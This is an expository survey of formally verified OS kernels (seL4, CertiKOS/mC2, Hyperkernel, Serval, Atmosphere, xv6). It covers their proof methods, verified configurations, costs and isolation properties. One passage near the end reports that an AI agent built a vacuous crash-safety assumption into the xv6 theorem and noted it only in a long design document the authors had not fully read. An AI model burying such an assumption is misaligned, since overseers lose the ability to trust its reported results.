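Retyping takes decisions about memory out of the kernel. The kernel proof has to show that retyping works, but not that any program allocates memory sensibly. A whole system may still depend on the user program that allocates memory, which developers can verify separately. Heiser also notes that the kernel cannot run out of memory because it has no heap, and a program that wants the kernel to store more objects has to supply the memory itself.

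The C code uses only a subset of the language. Programmers may not take the address of a local variable, because the proof treats local variables as separate from memory. They also may not call functions through pointers, use `goto`, or let one `switch` case fall through to the next. A small tool generates the C code that shifts and masks bits in packed structures, such as capabilities and page-table entries, along with a proof that this code is correct. Despite these limits, seL4's performance was comparable to that of other fast L4 microkernels, and its developers found that designing for proof was surprisingly often compatible with speed.

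### What functional correctness gives, and what it leaves out

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* lists termination and the absence of buffer overflows, undefined behaviour and code injection among the properties that follow from functional correctness with no further work. The correspondence proof already has to show that loops end and that the parser's checks never fail.

The refinement proof carries any property of the form "if P holds before a call, Q holds after it" from the specification to the code. For example, a proof that mapping a page never changes the derivation tree needs only the abstract definitions, not the linked list that implements the tree.

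Isolation between programs requires a further proof and depends on the system's configuration. If the first process gives every program a capability for all of memory, the kernel still behaves as specified, but no program is protected from the others. The integrity theorem therefore assumes a suitable distribution of capabilities.

Refinement does not always carry confidentiality over to the code, because a kernel could leak a secret through its choice among the outcomes the specification permits. For example, it could run thread 1 next if a secret bit is 0 and thread 2 if it is 1. The 2009 abstract scheduler allows either choice, but a program that sees which thread runs learns the bit. The information-flow proof had to use a version of the abstract specification that does not leave such choices open.

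The theorem does not cover how long a call takes, because neither the specification nor the formal semantics of C describes the running time of kernel code. Binary analysis gives bounds on the running time.

### Which versions are verified

Each proof applies to a particular configuration, meaning a fixed choice of architecture, platform and build options. Changing an option can produce an unverified kernel. Much of the specification, including threads and message passing, is common to all architectures. Page tables and some other parts differ, so each architecture needs its own proofs.

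The first proof, completed in 2009, was for a 32-bit Arm processor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release* (2020) added functional correctness for 64-bit RISC-V, and a talk at the seL4 Summit (2024) reported it for AArch64, the 64-bit version of Arm. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later results announced by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones.

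| Configuration | Abstract specification to C | Integrity and confidentiality | C to binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | both proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | proved | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS | only down to the executable specification | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | proved | both proved (confidentiality in August 2026) | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | both proved | no |
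| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | proved (June 2026) | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | no | no |

The "32-bit Arm" row describes one platform, the Sabre Lite board. A configuration for another 32-bit Arm platform, with floating-point support, has only a functional correctness proof. On Arm, the functional correctness proof includes the fast path, a hand-optimised route through the kernel for common messages. *Verified Configurations* lists the fast-path proof for RISC-V as in progress, and the x86 configuration has no fast path. None of the proofs covers the kernel's start-up or an IOMMU's translation of device addresses.

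Nick Spinale of Colias Group has resumed work, with funding from the seL4 Foundation, on the binary toolchain that the original developers built for 32-bit Arm. The work is meant to strengthen, extend and generalise the toolchain, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

Proofcraft's June 2026 result is the first functional-correctness proof for any MCS configuration. In the standard kernel, a critical task can get enough processor time by having the highest priority, but it may then block everything else for too long. The MCS kernel lets a system designer give each task a budget of processor time. In Heiser's example, an Ethernet driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can interrupt a control loop often without taking more than 20% of the processor. The specification must now include the current time and each task's remaining budget, and the change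 affects much of the kernel's interface as well as its scheduler. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), work on the MCS proofs uncovered some of the bugs fixed in that release. Proofcraft is now porting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

Adding platforms within an architecture is becoming easier. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. Its later *Development Roadmap* reports verification support for all Arm platforms. The wider project aims to let people without verification expertise move the proofs to a new platform.

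All the verified configurations run on a single core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) states that the proofs hold when the kernel runs sequentially and without interference. seL4 also has an unverified multicore version, in which all cores share one kernel and a lock admits one core at a time. The lock adds substantial overhead because seL4's system calls are so short. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney measured this overhead at around 50% on critical operations, according to the summit abstracts.

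A multikernel runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy is still a sequential program, so the existing proof can largely apply to it, provided someone proves that the other copies and their user programs do not interfere with its memory. Applications can still use several cores, but the kernel copies need no shared lock. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a static version, with completion scheduled for the third quarter of 2028 on the roadmap. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, has built a prototype of another design, in which a single kernel on one core handles system calls and scheduling for all the others, but has only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct.

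## Layered, solver-friendly and Rust-based kernel specifications

A kernel built with CertiKOS, a framework from Yale University, can share memory between cores, unlike the seL4 multikernel. Gu, Shao and colleagues used CertiKOS to build and verify mC2, a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly (*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, 2019). mC2 runs on several cores and has fine-grained locks, each protecting one piece of shared data, so cores that need different pieces don't wait for one another. The proof is in Rocq.

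### Layers in CertiKOS

CertiKOS divides a kernel into a stack of small modules with an interface between each module and the next. Each interface describes an assembly-level machine extended with abstract state and with operations called primitives. A module's code uses the primitives of the interface below it, and the proof shows that the code implements the interface above. In his reading notes on *CertiKOS*, the 2016 conference paper about mC2, Alastair Reid counts more than 30 layers, each adding one feature.

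For example, one module implements the queues of waiting threads in C as doubly linked lists. The interface above it hides the memory that holds the pointers and offers enqueue and dequeue operations on a mathematical list. The scheduler is in a higher layer, and its proof deals only with the mathematical list.

Each layer's proof establishes a strong form of refinement called contextual refinement. For a module M, it states:

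```
for every program P that runs safely on the upper interface:
    every behaviour of  P together with M, on the lower interface,
    is a behaviour of   P alone, on the upper interface
```

P can be any program, including the next module up, so the proofs of neighbouring layers combine into one proof for the whole stack. The bottom interface models a multicore x86 machine in 943 lines of Rocq, and the top one specifies the system calls in 450 lines. Because of the combined proof, theorems about a user program running on the top interface also hold when it runs with the real kernel code on the bottom interface.

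A verified compiler, CompCertX, translates the C modules, so the theorem is about assembly code. The thread-switching function has to be written directly in assembly because it swaps one thread's stack and instruction pointer for another's, which no ordinary C function may do.

### Proving a lock one core at a time

A lock's correctness depends on what the other cores do. mC2's ticket lock has two counters, t for the next ticket to hand out and n for the ticket whose turn it is.

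```
void acq() {
    uint my_t = FAI_t();           // return t and add 1 to it, atomically
    while (get_n() != my_t) {}     // wait for my turn
    pull();                        // proof only: this core now has the data
}
void rel() {
    push();                        // proof only: this core gives the data back
    inc_n();                       // next ticket's turn
}
```

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Concurrent Abstraction Layers*, describe how the specification represents shared state. Every use of a shared primitive adds an event to a log, and the state is whatever the log implies. For example, the value of t is the number of `FAI_t` events so far. Suppose that cores 1 and 2 each call a function `foo`, which acquires the lock, performs two operations f and g, and releases the lock. One run might look like this at three levels of the stack:

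```
below the lock:  1.FAI_t  2.FAI_t  2.get_n  1.get_n  1.pull  1.f
                 2.get_n  1.g  1.push  1.inc_n
                 2.get_n  2.pull  2.f  2.g  2.push  2.inc_n
above the lock:  1.acq  1.f  1.g  1.rel  2.acq  2.f  2.g  2.rel
above foo:       1.foo  2.foo
```

The lowest-level log has many possible interleavings. The top-level log has only two, `1.foo 2.foo` and `2.foo 1.foo`, so code that calls `foo` can treat it as a single step.

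The proof of the lock considers one core at a time. An environment context represents all the other cores. It is a function that takes the log so far and returns the events that those cores add next. Once that function is fixed, the core being considered runs like a sequential program that sometimes receives a list of events from outside. The proof must succeed for every environment context that obeys certain rules, for example, that a core holding the lock releases it within m steps. A further proof shows that each core, running the same code, obeys the rules that the others rely on. The single-core results then combine into a result for the whole machine.

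Under the same rules, if the hardware gives every core a turn within k steps, a waiting core repeats the loop at most k × m × (number of cores) times, so the wait always ends. The CertiKOS proof uses this argument to show that every system call eventually returns.

An early version of the lock waited while `get_n() < my_t`. It passed all the project's tests, but the proof failed because the 32-bit counters can overflow. After `t` wraps around, a core can draw ticket 0. Since `n` is never less than 0, that core enters at once, even if another core holds the lock. Waiting while `get_n() != my_t` makes the lock correct on any machine with fewer than 2³² cores.

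The `pull` and `push` operations catch code that touches shared data without taking the lock. In the proof, each block of shared memory has one valid copy, held either in shared memory or by one core. `pull` moves it to the core and `push` moves it back. A core that touches a block without the valid copy gets stuck, so proving that no core ever gets stuck rules out data races. Because other cores cannot interfere with a block between `pull` and `push`, the proof has to consider their actions only before atomic instructions, pulls and pushes.

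The machine model assumes sequential consistency, which x86 processors do not provide. Gu and colleagues expect the proof to hold under x86-TSO too, because locks order all ordinary memory accesses, but they have not formalised that argument.

### Hyperkernel's calls without loops

The seL4 and CertiKOS proofs are largely handwritten. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) designed *Hyperkernel*, a kernel based on xv6, so that Z3 could do the proving. It runs on one core with interrupts disabled in the kernel, and its 50 handlers for system calls, exceptions and interrupts contain no unbounded loops.

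The `dup` call shows what had to change. A Unix process refers to its open files by small numbers called file descriptors. The kernel keeps a table of descriptors for each process and counts how many descriptors refer to each file. In POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, `dup(oldfd)` creates a second descriptor for the same file and must return the lowest unused number. In Hyperkernel, the caller names the new descriptor. Leaving out the checks on `oldfd`, the two versions look roughly like this:

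```
dup(oldfd):                             // POSIX
    for fd = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if table[fd] is unused:
            table[fd] = table[oldfd]
            add 1 to the file's count
            return fd
    return error

dup(oldfd, newfd):                      // Hyperkernel
    if newfd is out of range or table[newfd] is in use:
        return error
    table[newfd] = table[oldfd]
    add 1 to the file's count
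    return 0
```

Hyperkernel's verifier unrolls loops, so the formula for the POSIX version grows with the size of the table. Z3 could handle a small descriptor table, but unrolling would fail for a search through all the pages of memory. The second version takes the same few operations regardless of table size. Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold and saw no noticeable increase in verification time.

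The kernel no longer finds a free descriptor number for the program. The program or its library has to track which descriptors are in use, and the call fails if the chosen one is taken. Programs that relied on the POSIX rule need changes. For example, the xv6 shell sets up a pipe by closing descriptor 1 (standard output) and calling `dup`, which must then return 1. With Hyperkernel's call, a program asks for 1 explicitly.

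The same principle applies throughout the interface. A program that wants memory names a free page, and the kernel checks that it is free. Cleaning up after a dead process would need a loop over its pages, so user programs do it one page per call. The kernel removes the process only when its counts of pages, descriptors and children have reached zero. Loading a program from disk also happens outside the kernel. Hyperkernel therefore guarantees less than a fully verified conventional Unix kernel would, since nothing ensures that a new process loads the right program. Nelson and colleagues note that seL4's interface would not fit this method, because revoking a capability can require an unbounded loop.

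### Two specifications for one kernel

Hyperkernel has two specifications, both written in Python. The lower-level one describes a state machine in 804 lines. For each system call, it gives a condition on the arguments and defines the new state if the condition holds. Otherwise, the call returns an error and the state stays the same. Z3 checks each handler against this specification separately.

If the programmer forgets to increase the file's count in `dup`, Z3 returns a counterexample in which process 32 has descriptor 1 open on file 1, whose count is 1, and calls `dup(1, 0)`. Afterwards the count is 2 in the specification but still 1 in the code.

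The check says nothing if the programmer makes the same mistake in both places. This happened. Some system calls decided that a slot in the file table was free by looking at its count, and others by looking at its type, and the two could disagree. The state machine and the C code had the same bug, so they matched. The higher specification exposed it. It consists of 263 lines of properties that must hold after every call, for example:

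```
for every file f:
    count(f) = the number of pairs (process, descriptor) that refer to f
```

It also uncovered two bugs in the calls that manage the IOMMU, where both the state machine and the code allowed a program to reclaim pages that a device's page table still used. To check that the state machine preserves the properties, Z3 does not need to analyze the C code again.

Formulas that count things can easily make a solver search forever, so Hyperkernel's verifier expresses a file's reference count as an ordering. For each file f, there must be an ordering of all the descriptors in which those that refer to f fill exactly the first count(f) places. When `dup` adds a reference, the count goes up by one and the new descriptor can swap into the next place. Programmers state such properties through a library that hides the encoding.

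The verifier works on LLVM IR, the intermediate code that the Clang compiler produces from C. LLVM IR has simpler semantics than C but still hides details such as the stack. Programmers may use `goto` and other features that seL4's C subset forbids. The theorem covers neither the C source nor the final binary. Separate checkers look for stack overflow in the compiled code and for overlapping symbols in the kernel image.

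### From compiler code to machine code

Serval extends the approach to machine code. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn an interpreter, a much simpler program, into a verifier. A RISC-V interpreter takes a machine state, reads the next instruction and computes the next state. When run symbolically, it produces a formula for the final state, which a solver can check.

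The method does not scale unaided. After a conditional branch, for instance, the program counter may have either of two values, and an interpreter that fetches an instruction from both at once produces a much larger formula. Serval includes a profiler that finds such bottlenecks, and the verifier's developer can then split the cases.

Serval has verifiers for RISC-V, 32-bit x86, LLVM and BPF, the instruction set that Linux uses for eBPF programs. The RISC-V verifier reads disassembled binaries, according to the project's repository, *serval sosp19*. Nelson and colleagues used Serval to verify versions of two systems that other groups had verified, CertiKOS in Coq and the security monitor Komodo in Dafny. They also found 18 new bugs in the Keystone security monitor and the Linux BPF compilers, and the developers fixed all of them. According to the *Hyperkernel* page of UNSAT, the research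 group behind both projects, Serval includes Hyperkernel's reference-counting encoding, so specifications can keep that form.

### Permissions in Verus

Hyperkernel was first written in Rust, but its developers abandoned that version, partly because Rust's ownership rules were awkward in a kernel with many entry points. Verus, a later verifier for Rust, uses those rules to do part of the proof.

In Rust, every value has one owner. The owner can lend it to any number of readers or to one writer, but not both at once, and the compiler rejects programs that break this rule. This removes much of the work of verifying C. When C code writes through a pointer p, a verifier must show that another pointer q points elsewhere before it can conclude that the value at q is unchanged. Rust's rules guarantee this for ordinary references, so Verus can give Z3 formulas about plain values, without a model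 of memory. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code. With invariants, loops need no fixed bound, but someone has to find the invariants.

Kernel data structures often break the ownership rule. In a doubly linked list, for example, each node has pointers to it from both sides. For such cases, Verus separates a pointer from the right to use it:

- `PPtr<T>` is a plain address, which code can copy freely.
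- `PointsTo<T>` is a permission to use the memory at one address, and it also records the value stored there. It is ghost data, which means that it exists only in the proof and the compiler erases it.

Rust's ownership rules apply to the permission even though it is ghost data, so no code can copy it. A function that increments a number in memory has roughly this specification:

```
fn increment(p, perm)        // perm is a ghost permission
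    requires   perm is for address p
               the value in perm is less than the maximum
    ensures    the value in perm is one more than before
```

Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so any later access through p fails to verify. An allocator hands out each page together with its permission, so two kernel objects cannot occupy the same page. The permission does the same job as `pull` and `push` in CertiKOS, but the Rust compiler tracks it. This leaves Z3 to reason mostly about which values the code computes.

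### Atmosphere

*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus to verify a complete microkernel of about 6,000 lines of Rust. Like seL4, the kernel leaves drivers and file systems to user processes. It uses raw pointers throughout, much as a C kernel would, although Rust programmers usually try to avoid them. It also allocates and frees its objects explicitly.

The main design decision is where to keep the permissions, and Atmosphere stores them flat. The process manager holds one map with the permissions for all threads, another for all processes, and so on, so a property of every thread is a single "for all" over a map. If each parent object instead held the permissions for its children, following the structure of the data, any statement about the whole tree would be recursive, and a solver can unroll a recursive definition only a limited number of times.

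Containers show the benefit. A container is a group of processes with a guaranteed share of memory and processor cores. Its parent gives it part of the parent's own share, so containers form a tree of unlimited depth. Each container has a ghost field, `path`, that lists its ancestors from the root down. The invariant on these paths needs no recursion:

```
for every container c and every position d in path(c):
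    the first d entries of path(c) = path(the container at position d)
```

If the root r has a child a, and a has a child b, then path(b) = [r, a]. The invariant requires path(a) = [r] at position 1 and path(r) = [] at position 0.

The same idea helps with page tables. When a kernel maps a new address, the proof must show that every other mapping is unchanged. NrOS, another Rust kernel with a page table verified in Verus, keeps its permissions in a hierarchy and needs about 200 lines of proof for this step, while Atmosphere needs about 30. Chen and colleagues also hide the definition of a well-formed tree from code that doesn't change the tree's shape, so the solver doesn't expand it needlessly.

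The top-level specification takes up 2,900 lines and describes each system call as a relation between the kernel state before and after it. For a successful `mmap`, which maps new memory over a range of addresses, it requires the following:

- Every page that the call allocates was free before.
- Each address in the range maps to its own new page.
- Addresses outside the range keep their old mappings.
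- Threads and other kernel objects stay as they were.

The last two conditions are easy to forget, but without them a kernel could satisfy the specification while corrupting something else. Unlike Hyperkernel's calls, `mmap` can handle many pages at once.

The specification also exposes the allocator's state, which records whether each page is free, mapped, part of a larger page, or in use by the kernel. The proof shows that the pages of different kernel objects never overlap and together make up all the pages the kernel has allocated, which rules out double use and leaks. Since a call's result depends only on the old state and the arguments, the specification has none of the nondeterministic choices that complicated seL4's confidentiality proof.

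Atmosphere runs on several cores, but a single lock covers the whole kernel, and the core that holds it keeps interrupts disabled. The proof can therefore treat each system call as sequential code. Page tables are the exception, because another core can walk them during an update, so the proof treats each page table write as a separate step and shows that it either leaves the address space unchanged or changes exactly one mapping.

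Because of the lock, mapping a large range or terminating a container can block other cores for long periods, and the specification sets no limit on the wait. Chen and colleagues suggest restartable versions of the long calls, as in seL4. The containers are less flexible than seL4's capabilities because a parent can take resources back only by terminating the child. This was deliberate, so that a verified user program can rely on its memory not disappearing while it runs.

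### Verified components in Rust

Other projects use Verus to verify one part of a system. VeriSMo is a security module for confidential virtual machines, whose memory AMD processors protect from the host that runs them. According to Chen and colleagues, its proof covers functional correctness and information flow. Most of its state can be expressed in safe Rust with few pointers, so it avoids the problems with recursive structures that shaped Atmosphere's design.

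CortenMM manages memory for Asterinas, a Rust kernel that runs Linux programs. It lets several cores change the same address space at once, which Atmosphere's lock prevents. Its proofs cover the basic page-table operations and the locking protocol, but not the rest of the kernel.

Asterinas developers are also involved in newer work on Verus. *KVerus* (2026) presents a tool that generates proofs for Rust code, and its developers thank the Asterinas community for help analysing whether specifications were correct. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for repairing concurrent proofs, cites Asterinas's Verus code.

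The table compares the complete kernels, with seL4 for reference.

| Kernel | Concurrency | Preemption inside the kernel | Interface restrictions | Specification style | Verified level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | one core | interrupts disabled, with polling at chosen points | callers supply the memory for kernel objects | abstract state machine that leaves some choices open | C; machine code for some versions |
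| mC2 (CertiKOS) | several cores, fine-grained locks | threads give up the processor through yield and sleep | every call must provably finish | stack of interfaces with atomic operations | assembly, through a verified compiler |
| Hyperkernel | one core | none | no unbounded loops; callers choose pages and descriptors | state machine plus general properties, in Python | LLVM IR |
| Atmosphere | several cores, one lock | none | resources return only when a container ends | conditions on the state before and after each call | Rust |

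## What full functional specifications have cost

The first proof that seL4's C code meets its specification took about 20 person-years. The verified part of the Atmosphere kernel took about 1.5 person-years. Two researchers working with AI agents finished the xv6 proof in 102 days, though these three figures do not cover the same work.

| | seL4, first proof (2009) | Atmosphere (2025) | xv6 (2026) |
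|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,048 lines of Rust | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Specification and proof | about 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20,098 lines of Verus | 1,597,440 lines of Rocq |
| Writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years | partly counted with the proof | already written |
| Tools and libraries | 9 person-years | used Verus, an existing tool | counted with the proof |
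| Proof for this kernel | 11 person-years | about 1.5 person-years | 102 days, two people with AI agents |

### Person-years, days and dollars

Klein and colleagues published the seL4 breakdown in 2014 and estimated that a second kernel of the same kind, built with their existing tools, would need 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the kernel itself. People still cite an older total of 25 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says this total covers everything from design to verification, including new research and tools. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list traces it to raw numbers from around 2012 and recommends using the 2014 paper instead.

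The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of C. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. That certification gives weaker assurance than the proof. (An earlier paper misprinted the rule of thumb as $10,000.) The proof looks expensive compared with ordinary software, since a standard cost-estimation tool gives 4 person-years for a conventionally engineered kernel of this size.

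Chen and colleagues report the total effort for Atmosphere as under 2.5 person-years in one place and around 2 in another, including 14 to 18 months on the verified code. They wrote the kernel three times. One person spent two months on a simple version to learn Verus, two people spent eight months on a working kernel, and one person spent four months on the final version, reusing half of the previous code. The rest of the effort went into unverified parts such as drivers and benchmarks.

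The 102 days for xv6 include building the program logic, the rules for reasoning about RISC-V code that the proof depends on. But Rocq, the Sail processor model and Iris, the Rocq library that the logic extends, already existed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count about 265,000 lines, such as rules for individual instructions, that are not specific to xv6 and could be reused for another RISC-V kernel. About 725,000 lines concern the xv6 kernel and 264,000 concern user programs. Tools generated most of the remaining lines.

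They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. They typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and the agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions at once. Roughly 9% of the session logs are missing, so the true counts are higher. The subscription price is flat, so it is a poor guide to the cost of processing 174 billion input tokens. It also leaves out the two authors' own time, which they did not report. If both had worked on the proof every day, they would have spent 204 person-days, still far below the 11 person-years for seL4.

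CertiKOS and Hyperkernel are harder to place in the table. Chen and colleagues report 14.9 lines of proof per line of code for CertiKOS, compared with 20 for seL4 and 3.3 for Atmosphere. This ratio means little for Hyperkernel because Z3 found the proofs, though that automation required redesigning the system calls.

### Why the ratios are hard to compare

The proof-to-code ratio is the most quoted measure of verification effort, but it depends heavily on which lines one counts. For xv6, dividing all the lines of Rocq by the lines of C and assembly gives 240:1. Leaving out tool-generated files, including the processor model and a dump of the kernel binary, gives 190:1. Counting only the lines about the xv6 kernel gives 109:1, and only the proofs of its functions, 67:1.

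The effort also depends on whether the proof covers source code or compiled code. The xv6 source compiles to 8,725 instructions, and the proof has to account for every one, including any changes the compiler made. For example, one C function divides by 360 to find the position of an entry in an array of 360-byte entries. GCC replaced the division with a shift by three bits and a multiplication by the inverse of 45 modulo 2⁶⁴. This gives the right answer only because the number being divided is always a multiple of 360, which the proof has to show. A proof about the C code would not need this step. For seL4, the separate check from C to binary took another 2 person-years. Atmosphere's proof stops at the Rust source and assumes that the compiler is correct, along with about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust that set up the hardware.

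Longer proofs can also take less time to check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents replace powerful search commands with long, explicit arguments that Rocq checks faster but no human would want to write. VeriSMo's developers instead let the solver run for longer, which brought their proof-to-code ratio down to 2:1. On the same server with one thread, VeriSMo takes 61 minutes to verify, while Atmosphere, which has a higher ratio, takes three and a half minutes. On a recent laptop, Atmosphere verifies in 15 seconds, so its developers can check the whole kernel after every edit.

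The full xv6 build takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. When an agent ported the development from Rocq to Lean, the Lean version was about half as long and compiled about five times faster. The proof-to-code ratio for the same project can therefore vary by about a factor of two.

The seL4 proof shows that every system call terminates. The xv6 proof does not show that system calls return, but it covers several cores, a file system and recovery after a power failure, none of which is in the seL4 proof.

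### Writing the specification and proving it

Writing the abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months and writing the executable one took three, together about 5% of the effort specific to seL4. While proving the first refinement step, the team changed the abstract specification about 300 times and the executable one about 200 times. About half of these changes fixed mistakes in the design or the algorithms, and the others made the proof easier.

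In Atmosphere, by contrast, about 14,300 of the 20,098 lines are specifications and only 5,800 are proofs and hints to the solver. Most of the specifications describe internal functions and invariants, not the system calls.

xv6 has 85,030 lines of function specifications, but nobody has to trust them. They are intermediate steps, and the top-level theorem does not mention them. If one promises something false, its own proof fails, and if it promises too little, the proof of some function that relies on it fails. To find out what a reader does have to trust, Kaashoek and Zeldovich listed every definition that the statement of the console theorem uses. Besides the Sail model, there are 630 definitions in 4,627 lines. Of these lines, 1,591 describe the permitted console output, and most of the others model the memory and devices.

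| Kernel | What the top-level specification describes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | all system calls | 4,900 (Isabelle) |
| Atmosphere | all system calls | 2,900 (Verus) |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | all system calls | 450 (Rocq) |
| Hyperkernel | all system calls, then general properties | 804 + 263 (Python) |
| xv6 | console output for a set of shell commands | 1,591 (Rocq) |

The 4,900-line seL4 specification is a third of the size of the C code only when both are measured in Isabelle, where the C takes up 15,000 lines. The xv6 figure is low partly because its theorem describes much less. Someone writing a new program for seL4 can look up what each call does in the specification. The 1,591 lines for xv6 describe what the shell may print after commands such as `echo`, `cat` and `grep`, and the descriptions of the system calls are among the 85,030 lines.

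Those descriptions are only as strong as the theorem required. The specification of `printk`, which prints kernel messages, guarantees that some bytes reach the console but not which ones, because the theorem doesn't depend on them. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich began proving the result about `echo`, they found that many of their system-call specifications were too weak. They strengthened these over many rounds of about an hour each, since every change to a specification affects the proofs that use it.

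A larger specification also makes each proof longer. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that in the seL4 project, effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, which grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement, so doubling a specification would roughly quadruple the work. In a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments, this pattern held for only about 50, though software verification was well represented among those 50.

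If the quadratic rule holds, splitting a kernel into k independent modules could in theory cut the work by a factor of k. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic and adds that a minimal microkernel has little modularity to exploit because its functions depend closely on one another.

A functional specification makes later proofs less work. Klein and colleagues proved seL4's integrity property in 7.4 person-months by working on the abstract specification, about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof about the C code. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of them spent removing nondeterministic choices from the specification and repairing the existing proofs.

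### Changing a verified kernel

A verified kernel needs a new proof whenever its code changes. For seL4, the size of the change was a poor guide to the cost:

| Change to seL4 | Cost of the new proof |
|---|---|
| small local optimisation, one day to write | 2–3 days |
| new system call that batches existing ones, one day to write | under a week or so (0.25 person-months) |
| fast path for messages | 5 person-months |
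| new way of managing the queue of ready threads | 9 person-months |
| reply capabilities | about 1 person-year |
| interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding reply capabilities to the kernel changed less than 5% of the code, but the new proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel creates these single-use capabilities when a thread receives a message, so that the thread can answer the sender. Previously, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Doing so during message passing broke several invariants, and each replacement had to hold for the whole kernel. According to Klein and colleagues, verification does remove one common kind of maintenance, fixing implementation bugs.

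By March 2026, seL4 had grown to 10,000–12,000 lines of code and its proofs to well over a million lines, according to Heiser. Much of that growth comes from new properties and new processor architectures.

The xv6 proof is about one particular binary, so even a trivial change to the source is a problem. Recompiling moves functions to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an old address breaks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. They could measure 25 of these updates:

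- The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts.
- The quickest took 2 minutes.
- The slowest took 12.2 hours. The C code had gained a new check, which changed a specification, and most of the kernel's addresses had moved as well.
- Together they took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project.

Scripts automated much of the work by regenerating the description of the binary. Updating the Sail model was sometimes harder. Adopting the version that fixed the bug in the accessed and dirty bits took 10.9 hours, because the page-table proofs had to change and the new version included other updates.

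Most of the xv6 updates were small, so their median is best compared with the days the seL4 team spent on a local optimisation, rather than with the person-year it spent on reply capabilities. The closest xv6 equivalent to the reply capabilities work was a change to the hardware model, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich replaced sequential consistency with a weaker memory model. An agent spent about two days on unworkable designs for the disk-block cache alone. After other agents reviewed the work for a few hours, it finished those proofs in about two hours. That is still much faster than the reply capabilities work, although it covers only one part of the kernel.

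### The work that remains for people

The work that has shrunk most is writing proofs once the statement and invariants are settled. Verus reduced it by handing most steps to a solver, and AI agents reduced it further, even for proofs about machine code that people would find extremely tedious to write. Both have also made it easy to repair proofs after a small change.

People still have to decide what to prove and in what terms. In the xv6 project, the longer prompts were mostly design decisions, and all the prompts together total about 160,000 words, three times the length of the paper. The agents' first specifications for the file system, for example, described the bytes in each disk block, and the proofs became unmanageable until the authors insisted on files and directories as the basic concepts. Three parts of the proof, including crash recovery, needed three attempts each. The authors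 also had to choose most of the invariants for data shared by several cores.

People also have to read the final theorem statement, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. At one point, the crash-safety theorem for xv6 assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, which made the theorem vacuous. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the authors had not read in full.

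The researchers also had experience that none of the totals include. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both researchers had worked on verified file systems for about a decade. A team without that background would probably need longer than 102 days, and no other team has yet repeated the work on a kernel of this size.

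## Isolation and information flow as properties to prove

A functional specification describes what each kernel call does. An isolation property rules out certain effects of one program on another, whatever calls the programs make. Integrity means a program can change only data it has authority to write, and confidentiality means it can learn only information it has authority to read.

We can detect a breach of integrity in one run by comparing memory before and after A's call and looking for a change that A had no right to make. Checking confidentiality requires two runs, because if the kernel returns 3 to B, B has learned something about A only if different behavior by A could have changed that value.

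### Integrity in seL4

seL4's capabilities determine who may do what, but a running system can hold hundreds of thousands of them. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, therefore work with a simpler policy, drawn as a graph. Each node stands for one component, with its threads, page tables and memory. Each edge is a kind of authority that one component has over another, such as Read, Write or Send.

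Their example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different classification levels. A small trusted program, the router manager, starts an untrusted copy of Linux as the router and gives it access to only one of these networks. They proved two theorems about kernel calls:

- **Integrity:** a call changes only what belongs to the caller or what the policy lets the caller affect. For example, a caller with Send authority may put a message into the registers of a thread that is waiting for one.
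- **Authority confinement:** if the capabilities in the system fit the policy before a call, they still fit it afterwards. Without this theorem, a program might acquire a new capability and then use it to write somewhere it shouldn't.

The theorems do not cover calls by the router manager, which has enough authority to break the policy, so someone has to verify its code separately. But nobody has to examine the millions of lines in the Linux router, because the theorems limit what any code in its place could change.

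### Noninterference

The usual definition of confidentiality is noninterference, an idea from Goguen and Meseguer. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) defines it for a state machine whose callers belong to domains, such as processes. A policy lists which domains may send information to which others.

```
for every sequence of calls α and every call a:
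    output(run(s0, α), a)  =  output(run(s0, purge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

Here run(s0, α) is the state the machine reaches from its initial state s0 after the calls in α, output(s, a) is what call a returns in state s, and dom(a) is the domain that makes the call. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every call by a domain that may not send information to v. So a caller must get the same answer whether or not the domains that may not send it information made any calls.

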